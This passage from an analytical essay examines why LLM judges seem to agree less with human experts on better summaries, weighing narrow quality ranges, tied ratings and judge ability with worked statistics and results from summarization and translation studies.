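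The human ratings and the judge's scores then vary together only because both contain T, so their covariance is the variance of T, written var(T). The human ratings have a variance of var(T) + var(h), where var(h) is the variance of the human errors. The judge's scores have a variance of var(T) + var(j), where var(j) is the variance of the judge's errors. Pearson's correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, which gives

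agreement = var(T) / √((var(T) + var(h)) · (var(T) + var(j))).

Agreement therefore depends on the spread of true quality as well as on the errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 for people and 0.5 for the judge. If the standard deviation of true quality is 1, agreement is 1 / √(1.09 × 1.25), or 0.86. If the spread of true quality is 0.3, agreement is 0.09 / √(0.18 × 0.34), or 0.36. If the spread is 0.1, agreement is 0.06.

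The first three rows of the next table describe this judge. The last row describes a much worse judge scoring a varied set of summaries. The percentages assume that quality and errors are normally distributed.

| Spread of true quality | Judge's error | Agreement with people | Standard deviation of judge's score minus human rating | Picks the better of two random summaries | Picks the better of two summaries whose true quality differs by 0.5 |
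|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 85% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 67% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 56% | 76% |
| 1 | 2.44 | 0.36 | 2.46 | 62% | 56% |

Agreement is 0.36 in both the second and the last row, although the judge in the last row makes errors almost five times as large. Someone who knew only the correlation couldn't tell the two cases apart.

Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) used two kinds of meter to measure how fast 17 people could breathe out. The correlation between the meters was 0.94 for the whole group, 0.88 for people below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 for people above it. Bland and Altman call it absurd to conclude that the meters agree less well within each group than overall. In their published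 readings, the differences between the meters had a standard deviation of 39 litres per minute for the whole group and 30 for people above 500. That upper group had just four people, but it shows that a correlation can fall while the measurements get closer together.

Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, distinguishes absolute reliability, the size of the errors, from relative reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. In a test of reaction times, noise of 30 milliseconds is a serious problem if people differ by 5 milliseconds and a minor one if they differ by 200. The correlations in research on judges measure relative reliability, but researchers often read them as measures of absolute reliability.

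A narrow range of quality can also lower a language-model judge's measured reliability. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists, and 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong. In simulations that kept this error rate and changed only how much the answers varied in quality, a common reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. The coefficient measures how consistently the checklist items rank the answers, not agreement with people, but a narrow range lowers both for the same reason. A wide range can also hide a higher error rate. The coefficient was 0.451 on one simulated set with a 10% error rate, and 0.457 on a more varied set with a 20% error rate.

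None of this proves that a narrow range caused the decline that Shen and colleagues found. The model assumes that the judge's errors are equally large at every level of quality, which contradicts the first view. But it does help estimate how much the range would have to narrow to produce the decline. GPT-4's agreement with the experts on relevance was 0.50 for the weakest system, Improve-abs, and 0.14 for BART. With the errors used above, the spread of true quality would have to be about 0.40 among Improve-abs's summaries and 0.16 among BART's, or 60% smaller. A difference that large should be visible in the human ratings.

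### Top systems in earlier human ratings

Researchers had reported that metrics do worse on top systems well before Peyrard's study. Rankel, Conroy and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Automatic Content Evaluation of News Summaries*, compared pairs of systems drawn from the 30 best in each year of TAC from 2008 to 2011. For each pair, they tested whether the human scores differed significantly, then whether the ROUGE scores did, and counted how often the two results matched. ROUGE-2 matched the human result 64% of the time when people had rated how well the summary met the reader's request, and 68% when people had checked which facts it contained. Earlier work on a wider set of systems had reported 81% and 89%.

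Rankel and colleagues took this as a sign that metrics are worse at telling systems apart near the top. Later papers, including Peyrard's, describe the result as a fall in correlation, but Rankel and colleagues deliberately avoided correlations. That choice doesn't remove the problem of narrow ranges. The top thirty systems are likely to be closer in quality than the full set, and people often found no clear difference between them either. In one of the 2011 tasks, only 5 of the 435 pairs differed significantly in how well they met the reader's request. A fair test would also need a group of weak systems that were equally close in quality, which the study didn't include.

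Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, collected human scores for 25 leading systems on CNN/DailyMail by asking crowdworkers which facts from the reference summary could be inferred from each system's summary. They calculated metrics' system-level correlations with human scores for smaller and smaller groups of the best systems. On the older TAC scores, ROUGE-2's correlation with human scores fell as the group shrank. On the new scores, it stayed high when the group contained only abstractive systems or only extractive ones. Every metric's correlation fell when the group mixed the two kinds.

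So agreement doesn't always fall near the top. Averaging may be part of the reason. If a scorer's errors on different articles are unrelated, averaging over 100 articles makes them ten times smaller. In the model above, agreement would then return to 0.86 even for systems whose true averages have a spread of only 0.1. But averaging can't remove a consistent preference for one kind of system, which could have been the problem when extractive and abstractive systems were mixed.

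### Telling a worse judge from a narrower range

The size of the errors can help separate the two explanations. Bland and Altman recommend plotting the difference between two measurements of the same thing against their average. If the differences are more scattered at one end of the plot, the measurements really do agree less there. They found this pattern in a measurement of heart function, where two methods differed much more at high values than at low ones. For a language-model judge, a researcher could subtract the judge's average harshness and then compare how scattered the remaining differences are for good and bad systems.

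However, this test can make a useless judge look good. If people give nearly all of a system's summaries full marks, a judge that scores everything 5 will have very small errors, even though it can't tell the summaries apart.

A better test is to take pairs of good summaries and pairs of bad summaries, with the same gap in quality within every pair, say half a point, and count how often the judge picks the better summary in each group. If the judge does equally well on both groups, its lower correlation on good summaries is probably due to their narrower range of quality. If it does worse on the good pairs, the first view is right. For example, a judge that gives every good summary a 5 would do no better than chance on those pairs.

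Human ratings contain errors too. When summaries are nearly equal, a half-point gap between two ratings is mostly human error, which the judge can't be expected to reproduce. In the model, the same judge picks the higher-rated of two summaries whose ratings differ by half a point 71% of the time when the spread of true quality is 1, but 63% when it is 0.3 and 53% when it is 0.1, so it would seem to get worse even on this test. Averaging over four times as many raters would halve the human errors and raise the first two figures to 75% and 71%, much closer to the judge's actual reliability.

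## Third view: reliability depends on how able the judge is

On the third view, judges make more mistakes on good summaries, but only when the summaries are too good for that particular judge. *JudgeBench*, a 2025 collection of tests for judges, is based on the idea that as models improve, their responses become more sophisticated and require a stronger judge to evaluate. If so, the slight negative correlation between ChatGPT's and the experts' consistency scores for T5's summaries would be due to ChatGPT's limited ability, and a better model could score the same summaries well.

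GPT-4 was a stronger model than ChatGPT, but its agreement with the experts on relevance fell more steeply as the summaries improved. This rules out a simple version of the third view, in which a stronger judge's reliability always declines less. Anyone who holds the third view has to explain which abilities a judge needs and why scoring good summaries requires more of them.

### Surface faults and deep faults

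A judge needs little ability to catch surface faults. It can notice bad grammar without seeing the article, and can catch an invented name by searching the article for it. Deeper faults, which good systems still leave, take closer reading to catch.

In the article about the swimming pool, the council closed it until May because of rust in the roof. The summary "The council has voted to close the public swimming pool" leaves out "until May", so readers may think the pool has closed for good. "Councillors split seven to two over the swimming pool" emphasizes the vote instead of the closure. "The council closed the pool because its roof was about to collapse" contains a conclusion that the article doesn't support. All three are fluent, and a judge that checked only for bad grammar, repetition and unfamiliar names would pass them.

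The best evidence that better writers make errors that are harder to catch comes from problems with known answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then marked solutions by all 15 as correct or incorrect, without an answer key. The better a model was at solving problems, the fewer of its wrong solutions the markers caught. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from the small Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

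Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so differences between the problems are unlikely to explain the result. A narrow range of quality is also an unlikely explanation, because the figure is the share of wrong solutions that the marker caught, not a correlation. The weaker models tended to contradict themselves, while the stronger ones made a mistake early on, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. The researchers also had another model look for surface errors, and it found fewer in the solutions of better solvers.

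The markers may also have been more lenient towards polished work. They accepted most correct solutions, whoever wrote them, and nearly all of those from the strongest models. A well-organised solution was therefore likely to pass whether it was right or wrong.

A small pilot study, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), found a similar difference in written answers. The author and a judge independently labelled the parts of each answer. At first they agreed on 28 of 30 parts. The author then added a label for parts that answered the question but claimed slightly more than the source did, and agreement on a new sample fell to 18 of 30. On a third sample, it was 20 of 30 with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and 22 of 30 with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. The samples are too small to rank the two judges. The author wasn't always right, and in a dispute over a dropped "most", decided on re-reading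 that the judge's version was better.

### How often a judge picks the better summary

A weak judge can still rank poor summaries, because they often differ a lot in quality. Suppose, as in the noise model used for the second view, that a judge's score equals the summary's true quality plus a random error with standard deviation s. When the judge compares two summaries, the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of s√2. The judge picks the better summary unless that difference outweighs the gap in quality, so if the errors are normally distributed

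P(picks the better summary) = Φ(gap / (s√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

| Gap in true quality | Stronger judge (s = 0.5) | Weaker judge (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 98% | 86% |
| 1.0 | 92% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 53% |

When two summaries differ by 1.5 points on a five-point scale, the weaker judge picks the better one about 86% of the time. When they differ by 0.1, both judges are close to guessing, and the stronger judge's advantage shrinks to three percentage points. To be right 86% of the time at that smaller gap, a judge would need an error of about 0.07, one-fifteenth of the weaker judge's. A moderately better judge may therefore look no better on close pairs.

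So far this is only the second view in another form, because each judge's error is the same for good and bad summaries. The third view also requires that weaker judges miss deep faults. Suppose two judges both have a random error of 0.5 points, but one doesn't detect deep faults. If two poor summaries differ by 1.5 points, 1.2 from surface faults and 0.3 from deep ones, the judge that detects both kinds picks the better summary 98% of the time and the other judge 96%. If two good summaries differ by 0.3 points, all from deep faults, the first judge is right 66% of the time and the second 50%.

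The two judges are almost equally reliable on the poor summaries, so testing them on such summaries would hardly show which judge to use on good ones. More articles wouldn't help the weaker judge, because it would miss the deep faults in every summary.

### Can a judge mark what it could not answer?

Some researchers make the stronger claim that a judge misses errors in anything it could not have got right itself. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) limits this to errors that take about as much expertise to catch as the right answer takes to produce. Other false claims conflict with arithmetic, grammar or cited evidence and are easy to catch.

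For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had finance professionals mark 1,200 model responses to difficult questions, many of them about business and finance. Judges agreed closely with the professionals only on questions that the judges could answer correctly themselves. Adding an expert's answer to the prompt largely solved the problem.

The maths results suggest one reason. Models that mark a solution often work out their own answer first and compare the two. On a set of hard problems, Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the model's own working in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct solution.

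In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the claim on 11 judges and 21 tasks. Each judge answered the questions itself, then marked answers from three other models, most of them weaker, as correct or incorrect. The researchers measured its marking with F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that the judge accepted). On MMLU-Pro, a set of university-level multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.75 out of 100 on questions it had answered correctly and 32.74 on the rest. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B scored 86.41 and 54.89. All 11 judges scored higher on the questions they had answered correctly.

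These gaps are weaker support for the claim than they seem, because F1 also depends on how many of the answers are right. A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would have a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of right answers. If 80% of the answers were right, its F1 would be 2 × 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 + 1), or 0.89. If 20% were right, its F1 would be 0.33. Questions that a strong judge can't answer are usually too hard for weaker models too, so fewer of the answers to them will be right. The 80% and 20% shares are invented but plausible, and they would give this judge almost the same two scores as Llama 3.1 405B.

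Lin and colleagues also attribute much of the gap to judges' tendency to approve answers. Llama 3.1 405B's acceptance rate exceeded the share of correct answers by 20 percentage points on MMLU-Pro and 28 on a set of creative-writing tasks. The near-perfect relevance scores GPT-4 gave the best summarization systems could reflect the same tendency.

To separate knowledge from this tendency, Lin and colleagues used a partial correlation, which measures how two things are related after removing the linear influence of a third. Let G be 1 if the judge answered the question correctly, J be 1 if its verdict was right, and A be 1 if the answer it was marking was right. Each is 0 otherwise. With r for an ordinary Pearson correlation, the partial correlation is

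r(G,J | A) = (r(G,J) − r(G,A) · r(J,A)) / √((1 − r(G,A)²) · (1 − r(J,A)²)).

Being able to answer a question helps a judge mark it only a little, and isn't enough to make the judge reliable. Across 11 judges and three datasets, the association between answering correctly and judging correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never reached 0.5. For Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU-Pro, it was 0.28. As a judge, Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 60% on MMLU-Pro questions that it had answered correctly and another model had not.

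The link became much stronger when Lin and colleagues put the judge's own answer in the prompt as a reference. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and passed 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. But on MMLU-Pro, adding the reference improved the marking only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions. A judge whose reference answer is wrong will tend to reject correct answers.

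### Faults a model could not repair

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) avoided the problem with F1 by using pairs with one right choice. The researchers started with a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly on maths, coding and logic. Gemini 3 Flash planted errors in the answers, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then tried to repair each answer twice, once with feedback explaining the fix and once without. The researchers kept the 574 cases in which only the version written with feedback fixed the error.

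When Gemini 3 Flash then judged these pairs, it chose the repaired version 87.7% of the time if it had been able to fix the same answer without feedback, and 72.2% if it had needed the feedback. The 15.5-point difference supports a link between fixing answers and judging them, but the model still chose the repaired version in most of the pairs where it had needed feedback. The errors it couldn't fix without feedback may also be harder for any judge to notice, in which case its failure to fix them isn't the cause of its lower accuracy.

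A stronger judge helped in one comparison and not in another. On the 574 pairs written by Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-8B itself chose correctly 67.6% of the time, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 80.8% of the time. On 205 similar pairs written by Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 54.4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.6%. This fits a version of the third view in which how much stronger the judge is than the writer matters more than the judge's ability alone.

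The judge could usually detect the planted errors, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the original answer to a corrupted copy that differed in little else between 96.6% and 99.4% of the time, depending on the type of error. The repaired versions also differed in style and structure, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge favoured stylistic changes over corrections. Two good summaries of one article also differ in many ways, so a judge may detect the important difference and still give it too little weight.

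In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) used a task closer to summarization. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles averaging 4,200 words and gave a reason for each choice. The models then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. Larger models answered and judged more accurately, and they changed their verdicts less often when the order of the answers was reversed.

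But when one of the two answers was the judge's own and it was wrong, the larger models' accuracy fell the most. DeepSeek-V3 judged more accurately than Llama 4 Scout overall but less accurately in these cases. This was partly because the models could recognise their own style. However, when Mahbub and Feng removed differences of style by having the judge rewrite the rival answer in its own words, it chose its own wrong answer even more often. It was probably favouring the answer that matched its own reading of the text. If so, a judge that has misread an article may mark down an accurate summary. A more able judge should misread fewer articles, but it may be harder to correct when it does.

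*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides evidence against the idea that a judge must be as able as the writer. Three models wrote solutions to difficult maths problems and then checked their own work step by step. Each model agreed with human experts' marks on a larger share of steps than it had got right. A model that approved every step would have had two equal shares, so the models must have caught some of their own errors. This shows only that a model can sometimes recognise a mistake it has just made, since even a slight ability to find errors would make the share of correct marks larger.

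### Is ability one quantity?

The third view is easiest to apply if judges can be ranked in a single order from weak to strong. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that such a ranking is possible. They used GPT-4o to write short explanations of correct answers to questions in medicine, law, science and other fields, and then a second version of each with one planted error. Some errors were invented facts or reversed logic. Others were overclaims, which made a cautious statement absolute, or omissions, which removed an important condition. Seven judges chose between the two versions, which were shown in both orders.

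Most judges were right more than 90% of the time on most kinds of error, so Li and colleagues also made a harder set of 139 pairs. In each pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the faulty one.

| Judge | All errors | Invented facts | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% | 80.8% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 71.8% | 38.3% |
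| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1% | 76.9% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 42.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 26.9% | 51.7% |

The best judge overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was among the worst on omissions, and two of the three weakest judges overall did best on them. The rank correlation between overall and omission results is −0.33, but seven judges and 30 omission pairs are far too few to show that stronger judges are worse at noticing omissions. Claude Haiku 4.5 also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 11 points on omissions in another subset, but that lead disappeared here.

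GPT-4o-mini's second place doesn't show skill, since random guessing would score 50%. Five of the seven judges scored below that, though only Claude Haiku 4.5 was far enough below for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Perhaps these judges detected the minor flaw in the correct answer and the extra facts in the faulty one, but missed the omission. If so, a judge that was better at detecting those other details would be more likely to choose the faulty answer.

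On the full set of 2,092 questions, the judges' ranking on omissions was nearly the reverse of their ranking on invented facts, with a correlation of −0.86. Much of that order depends on small differences between high scores, but Li and colleagues found the same reversal when a different model planted the errors. They conclude that their measures rank judges in at least three separate ways, by general ability, by how well they notice omissions, and by how well they keep to the right verdict when the style changes. The ranking also depended on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on JudgeBench, which has more reasoning, maths and coding.

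Zhou and colleagues found that, across all their problems, models that solved more problems also judged solutions more accurately. The relation was strong on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard ones greater ability helped little, and accuracy in maths levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the solutions came from strong models, GPT-4o was hardly more useful for filtering out wrong ones than Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show where the limit is for current models.

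### Which results apply to summaries

The finding about surface and deep faults should carry over to summaries most easily. It concerns the kinds of mistakes better writers make, and a summary, like a proof, can be consistent and well organised but still wrong.

The results on omissions are harder to apply to summaries. The judges that Li and colleagues tested saw a question and two answers but no source text, so they had to know the missing condition already. A judge of summaries has the article and can look for what is missing. But every summary leaves out most of the article, so an omission isn't a fault in itself. The judge has to decide whether the missing part mattered, without a planted error to make the right choice clear.

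The link between answering and judging probably applies best to consistency, because whether a summary's claim follows from the article usually has a right answer. A judge that misunderstands a passage may reject a true claim about it or accept a false one. Researchers could test this by asking a judge questions about each article and comparing its consistency scores on passages it understood with those on passages it didn't.

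Relevance and coherence have no single correct answer, so the nearest equivalent to a judge getting the answer right is being able to write an equally good summary itself. But the judge's own summary would be a poor standard because it would be only one of many acceptable versions. A judge that used it as a reference might mark down a summary merely for choosing different facts, much as ROUGE gives low scores to summaries that share few words with the reference.

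## Does the decline remain once ties and full marks are allowed for?

Tables in the appendix of the 2023 study list every system's average ratings and each judge's agreement with the experts on that system. The next three subsections use counts and group averages calculated from these tables to show how much of the decline could come from summaries that all received top marks. Shen and colleagues did not report these figures.

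### Full marks for consistency

The experts gave BART's 100 summaries an average of 4.94 out of 5 for consistency, so the summaries lost about 6 points in total. Each rating is the average of three whole-number scores, so any summary rated below 5 lost at least a third of a point. At most 18 summaries can therefore have fallen short, and the other 82 or more are tied at 5. The experts' ratings are tied for at least about 70% of the 4,950 possible pairs of summaries, and a judge can agree or disagree with the experts only about the order of the remaining pairs.

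The next table repeats the calculation for all 12 systems. Rounding in the published averages could lower a count by one. A dash means the average sets no minimum.

| System | Experts' average for consistency | Summaries with full marks, at least | ChatGPT's agreement | GPT-4's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-ext-abs | 4.96 | 88 | 0.09 | can't be calculated |
| Closed book decoder | 4.95 | 85 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
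| BART | 4.94 | 82 | −0.07 | 0.35 |
| T5 | 4.93 | 79 | −0.09 | 0.39 |
| Pegasus | 4.91 | 73 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Multi-task | 4.90 | 70 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| ROUGESal | 4.82 | 46 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Fast-abs-rl | 4.67 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Pointer Generator | 4.65 | – | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Bottom-Up | 4.25 | – | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 | 3.40 | – | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Improve-abs | 3.27 | – | 0.40 | 0.53 |

ChatGPT's agreement averages 0.32 over the five systems that experts rated below 4.7 and 0.06 over the seven they rated above 4.8. Among those seven, agreement is almost unrelated to quality (correlation −0.11). The pattern is similar for fluency, where agreement averages 0.28 over the four systems rated 4.5 or lower and 0.04 over the eight rated 4.74 or higher. So on these two dimensions, most of the decline is a drop between systems whose ratings vary and systems whose ratings hardly vary.

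A judge could show part of this drop without getting any worse. Suppose it marks down 60% of the summaries that contain a fault and 20% of those that don't. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.41 when half of a system's summaries are faulty, but 0.28 when only 10% are. The faults that remain in a good system's summaries are probably milder too, which would lower the correlation further.

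But full marks can't fully explain ChatGPT's low agreement with the experts. GPT-4 scored the same summaries and was compared with the same tied ratings, yet its agreement was between 0.35 and 0.39 for BART, T5 and Pegasus, while ChatGPT's averaged −0.05. The experts' ratings of these systems therefore still contained differences that a judge could detect, and ChatGPT missed them. This is the study's best support for the third view.

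It is weak support, because GPT-4 rarely marked these summaries down. Its average for BART was 4.97, so if it scored in whole numbers, it gave at most three of the 100 summaries less than 5. With so few low scores, one summary can decide the correlation. GPT-4's average for the multi-task system was 4.99, so it took one point off one summary. The published correlation of −0.04 is what would result if the experts had marked down about 14 summaries but not that one. If that summary had been one of the 14, the correlation would have been about 0.25.

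Adjusting for ties doesn't solve the problem, because no coefficient can recover an order among summaries that the experts scored equally. ChatGPT's decline remains with Kendall's τ-b, which adjusts for ties, at meta-correlations of −0.64 for consistency and −0.61 for fluency. GPT-4's decline on consistency is less robust, with meta-correlations of −0.60 using Spearman's ρ, −0.24 using τ-b and −0.10 using Pearson's r.

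### How much the ratings vary

Measuring how much the experts' ratings vary among each system's summaries would test the second view directly. The standard deviations in the appendix, such as BART's 0.02 for consistency, can't be measures of that variation.

Ratings that move in steps of a third of a point and average 4.94 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.13, so the reported 0.02 appears to measure only how much the three experts differed on the same summary. If so, they disagreed about at most five of BART's summaries, and more than 90 must have received full marks. The paper doesn't report the variation between summaries, but anyone could calculate it from the public SummEval ratings.

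### Coherence and the older metrics

Coherence is a fairer test because neither the experts' average scores (2.28 to 4.18) nor ChatGPT's (1.70 to 3.54) come near the top of the scale. ChatGPT's agreement with the experts averages 0.31 over the three least coherent systems and 0.30 over the three most coherent. As the second view predicts, agreement does not decline when there is no ceiling effect. This result is uncertain, however, because rewording the prompt changed the meta-correlation from about zero to −0.56.

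If narrow or tied human ratings lower agreement on the best systems, they should lower it for every scorer compared with those ratings, including older metrics. Shen and colleagues calculated meta-correlations for seven older metrics (versions of ROUGE, BERTScore and BARTScore), for ChatGPT with two prompts, and for GPT-4. On consistency, all ten meta-correlations are negative, ranging from −0.26 to −0.82. A shared cause, such as the tied ratings, would explain this well.

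On coherence, the trends range from 0.56 for ROUGE-2 to −0.92 for BARTScore. The ratings can't explain such different trends, so something in the scorers must explain them. BARTScore may be a special case, since the model it uses also generated some of the best summaries.

All ten values are negative again for relevance, from −0.08 to −0.96, even though the experts' average scores go no higher than 4.26. The top systems' summaries may have differed less in relevance than the other systems' summaries did. If so, the ratings could account for part of even GPT-4's steep decline.

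### GPT-4's generosity on relevance

GPT-4's decline on relevance is the steepest in the study. The experts' ratings of Pegasus's 100 summaries fell a total of 74 points short of full marks, while GPT-4's fell only 4 points short. If GPT-4 used whole numbers, it gave at least 96 of the summaries a 5, so at least 92% of the pairs were tied.

This limits how closely GPT-4's scores can correlate with the experts'. Even if GPT-4 had marked down exactly the four summaries the experts rated lowest, the Spearman correlation could not have been much above 0.35.

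| System | Experts' average for relevance | GPT-4's average | Highest agreement possible, roughly | GPT-4's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | 4.26 | 4.96 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| BART | 4.25 | 4.95 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| T5 | 4.23 | 4.97 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Unified-ext-abs | 3.85 | 4.95 | 0.4 | 0.17 |

On the weakest system, Improve-abs, GPT-4's average score was 3.87 and its agreement was 0.50, which is higher than it could have reached on any of these four systems. Its generous scoring therefore explains much of the decline, but not all of it, because GPT-4 also fell well short of the highest agreement possible on three of the four. On Pegasus, the experts rated the few summaries that GPT-4 marked down no worse than the rest.

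It is still unclear whether GPT-4 failed to notice the differences between these summaries or noticed them and gave full marks anyway.

ChatGPT's scores for relevance are harder to explain. Its averages for BART, T5 and Pegasus were between 4.10 and 4.41, and the experts' were also below the top of the scale. Its agreement with the experts still averaged only 0.21 on those three systems, against 0.38 on the other nine. The cause could be a narrower range of quality or a real difficulty with good summaries. The decline could also be due to chance, because it was not statistically significant.

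A statistical model can allow for harshness and for how raters use the scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) had 17 small open language models score the SummEval summaries. It then estimated each summary's quality, each rater's harshness, how hard it was to get high marks on each dimension, and how big a step each mark on the scale represented. A rating counted as hard to predict if it was still far from what these estimates implied. Consistency ratings were hard to predict on 75% of summaries for the judges and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the judges and 57% for people.

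So judges' trouble with consistency goes beyond being too harsh or too generous. But the model gives each summary a single quality score across all four dimensions, so a well-written summary with a false claim fits the model badly whoever does the rating. Cong and colleagues also didn't test whether this trouble increases with quality.

### The same decline in translation

Translation researchers have far more ratings to work with. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) used translations in which trained linguists had marked the errors. Each translation starts at 0 and loses 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. The researchers called a translation high-quality if it had no major errors. Their main test used several systems' German translations of the same English passages. For each passage, the researchers correlated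 a metric's scores for the different translations with the linguists' scores, then averaged the correlations over the passages.

| Scorer | All translations | High-quality translations only | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.46 | 0.37 | 20% |
| MaTESe | 0.34 | 0.25 | 26% |
| MetricX-23 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 33% |
| COMET | 0.46 | 0.20 | 56% |
| BERTScore | 0.33 | 0.13 | 59% |

Every scorer that Agrawal and colleagues tested agreed less with the linguists on the high-quality translations. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to list a translation's errors, is the scorer most like a judge of summaries. Sample size can't explain the lower agreement, because the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the same size as the high-quality set from the full set for comparison.

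The researchers did not control for the spread of quality. All the high-quality translations score between 0 and −4, and many are tied, which the researchers suggest may have caused the decline. To rule this out, they would have needed a set of poor translations that were equally close to one another in quality. That kind of comparison undermined the earlier claim about summarization metrics.

The sizes of the falls also suggest that ties matter. The correlations for GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe fell least, and both metrics work by finding errors, so they can give two flawless translations the same score. Most of the others produce decimals that are almost never equal, so they rank one tied translation above another, and the correlation penalizes them for it. COMET's fall of 56% may therefore overstate how much worse it is at ranking good translations.

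The researchers also tested whether the scorers could recognise a translation with no errors, a task that doesn't involve ranking. GEMBA-MQM did this best overall, but it often gave full marks to GPT-4's own translations when the linguists had found errors in them.

### Do newer judges still bunch their scores?

Many models released after GPT-4 also score generously. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 open judges score chatbot answers one at a time. The answers came in pairs, with one of each pair preferred by GPT-4. The next table gives the results for two of the judges, calculated from the published rates.

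| Judge and scale | Preferred answer scored higher | Tied | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 5 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 10 | 61% | 27% | 12% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 17% | 69% | 14% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34% | 34% | 32% |

A longer scale broke many of the ties, but it helped only one of these judges. Llama 3's share of correct orderings rose by 11 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 4. InternLM2.5's share of correct orderings rose by 17 points and its share of wrong ones by 18, so its extra distinctions were no better than guesses.

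A scale with more values also does little if the judge uses few of them. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score about two-thirds of the time. The range of the scale can also change the scores. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) compared the usual 1 to 5 with an unusual range of 0.74 to 1.48 and found that the scores of more capable judges generally shifted less between the two.

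How much the scores bunch depends on the model. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two open models from OpenAI spread their marks for maths solutions across a ten-point scale, while two Qwen3 models gave most solutions a mark close to 10. The larger Qwen3 model did this more than the smaller one, so greater ability alone does not prevent bunching. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) likewise found that larger models did not consistently come closer to people in how widely they separated good texts from bad. Some models did come close to people on relevance and coherence in SummEval.

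High scores may also be deserved. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores for reference translations and summaries with their scores for real systems' outputs. Every judge gave the outputs a lower average score and a wider range of scores. The references' scores therefore bunched together at least partly because the texts were good, and not because the judges were unable to use the scale.

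### Reading the judge's probabilities

Before a model prints a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Suppose it gives one summary a 70% chance of a 5 and a 30% chance of a 4, and another a 95% chance of a 5 and a 5% chance of a 4. It will normally print 5 for both. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, breaks the tie by giving 4.7 and 4.95.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that this weighted average consistently worked better than taking the most likely score, which produced more ties than any other method tested. But when a judge writes out its reasoning first, it often puts nearly all the probability on one score, so the average adds little. Shen and colleagues' main prompt asked for a reason before the score, so averaging may recover less information from it than from a prompt that asked for the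 score alone.

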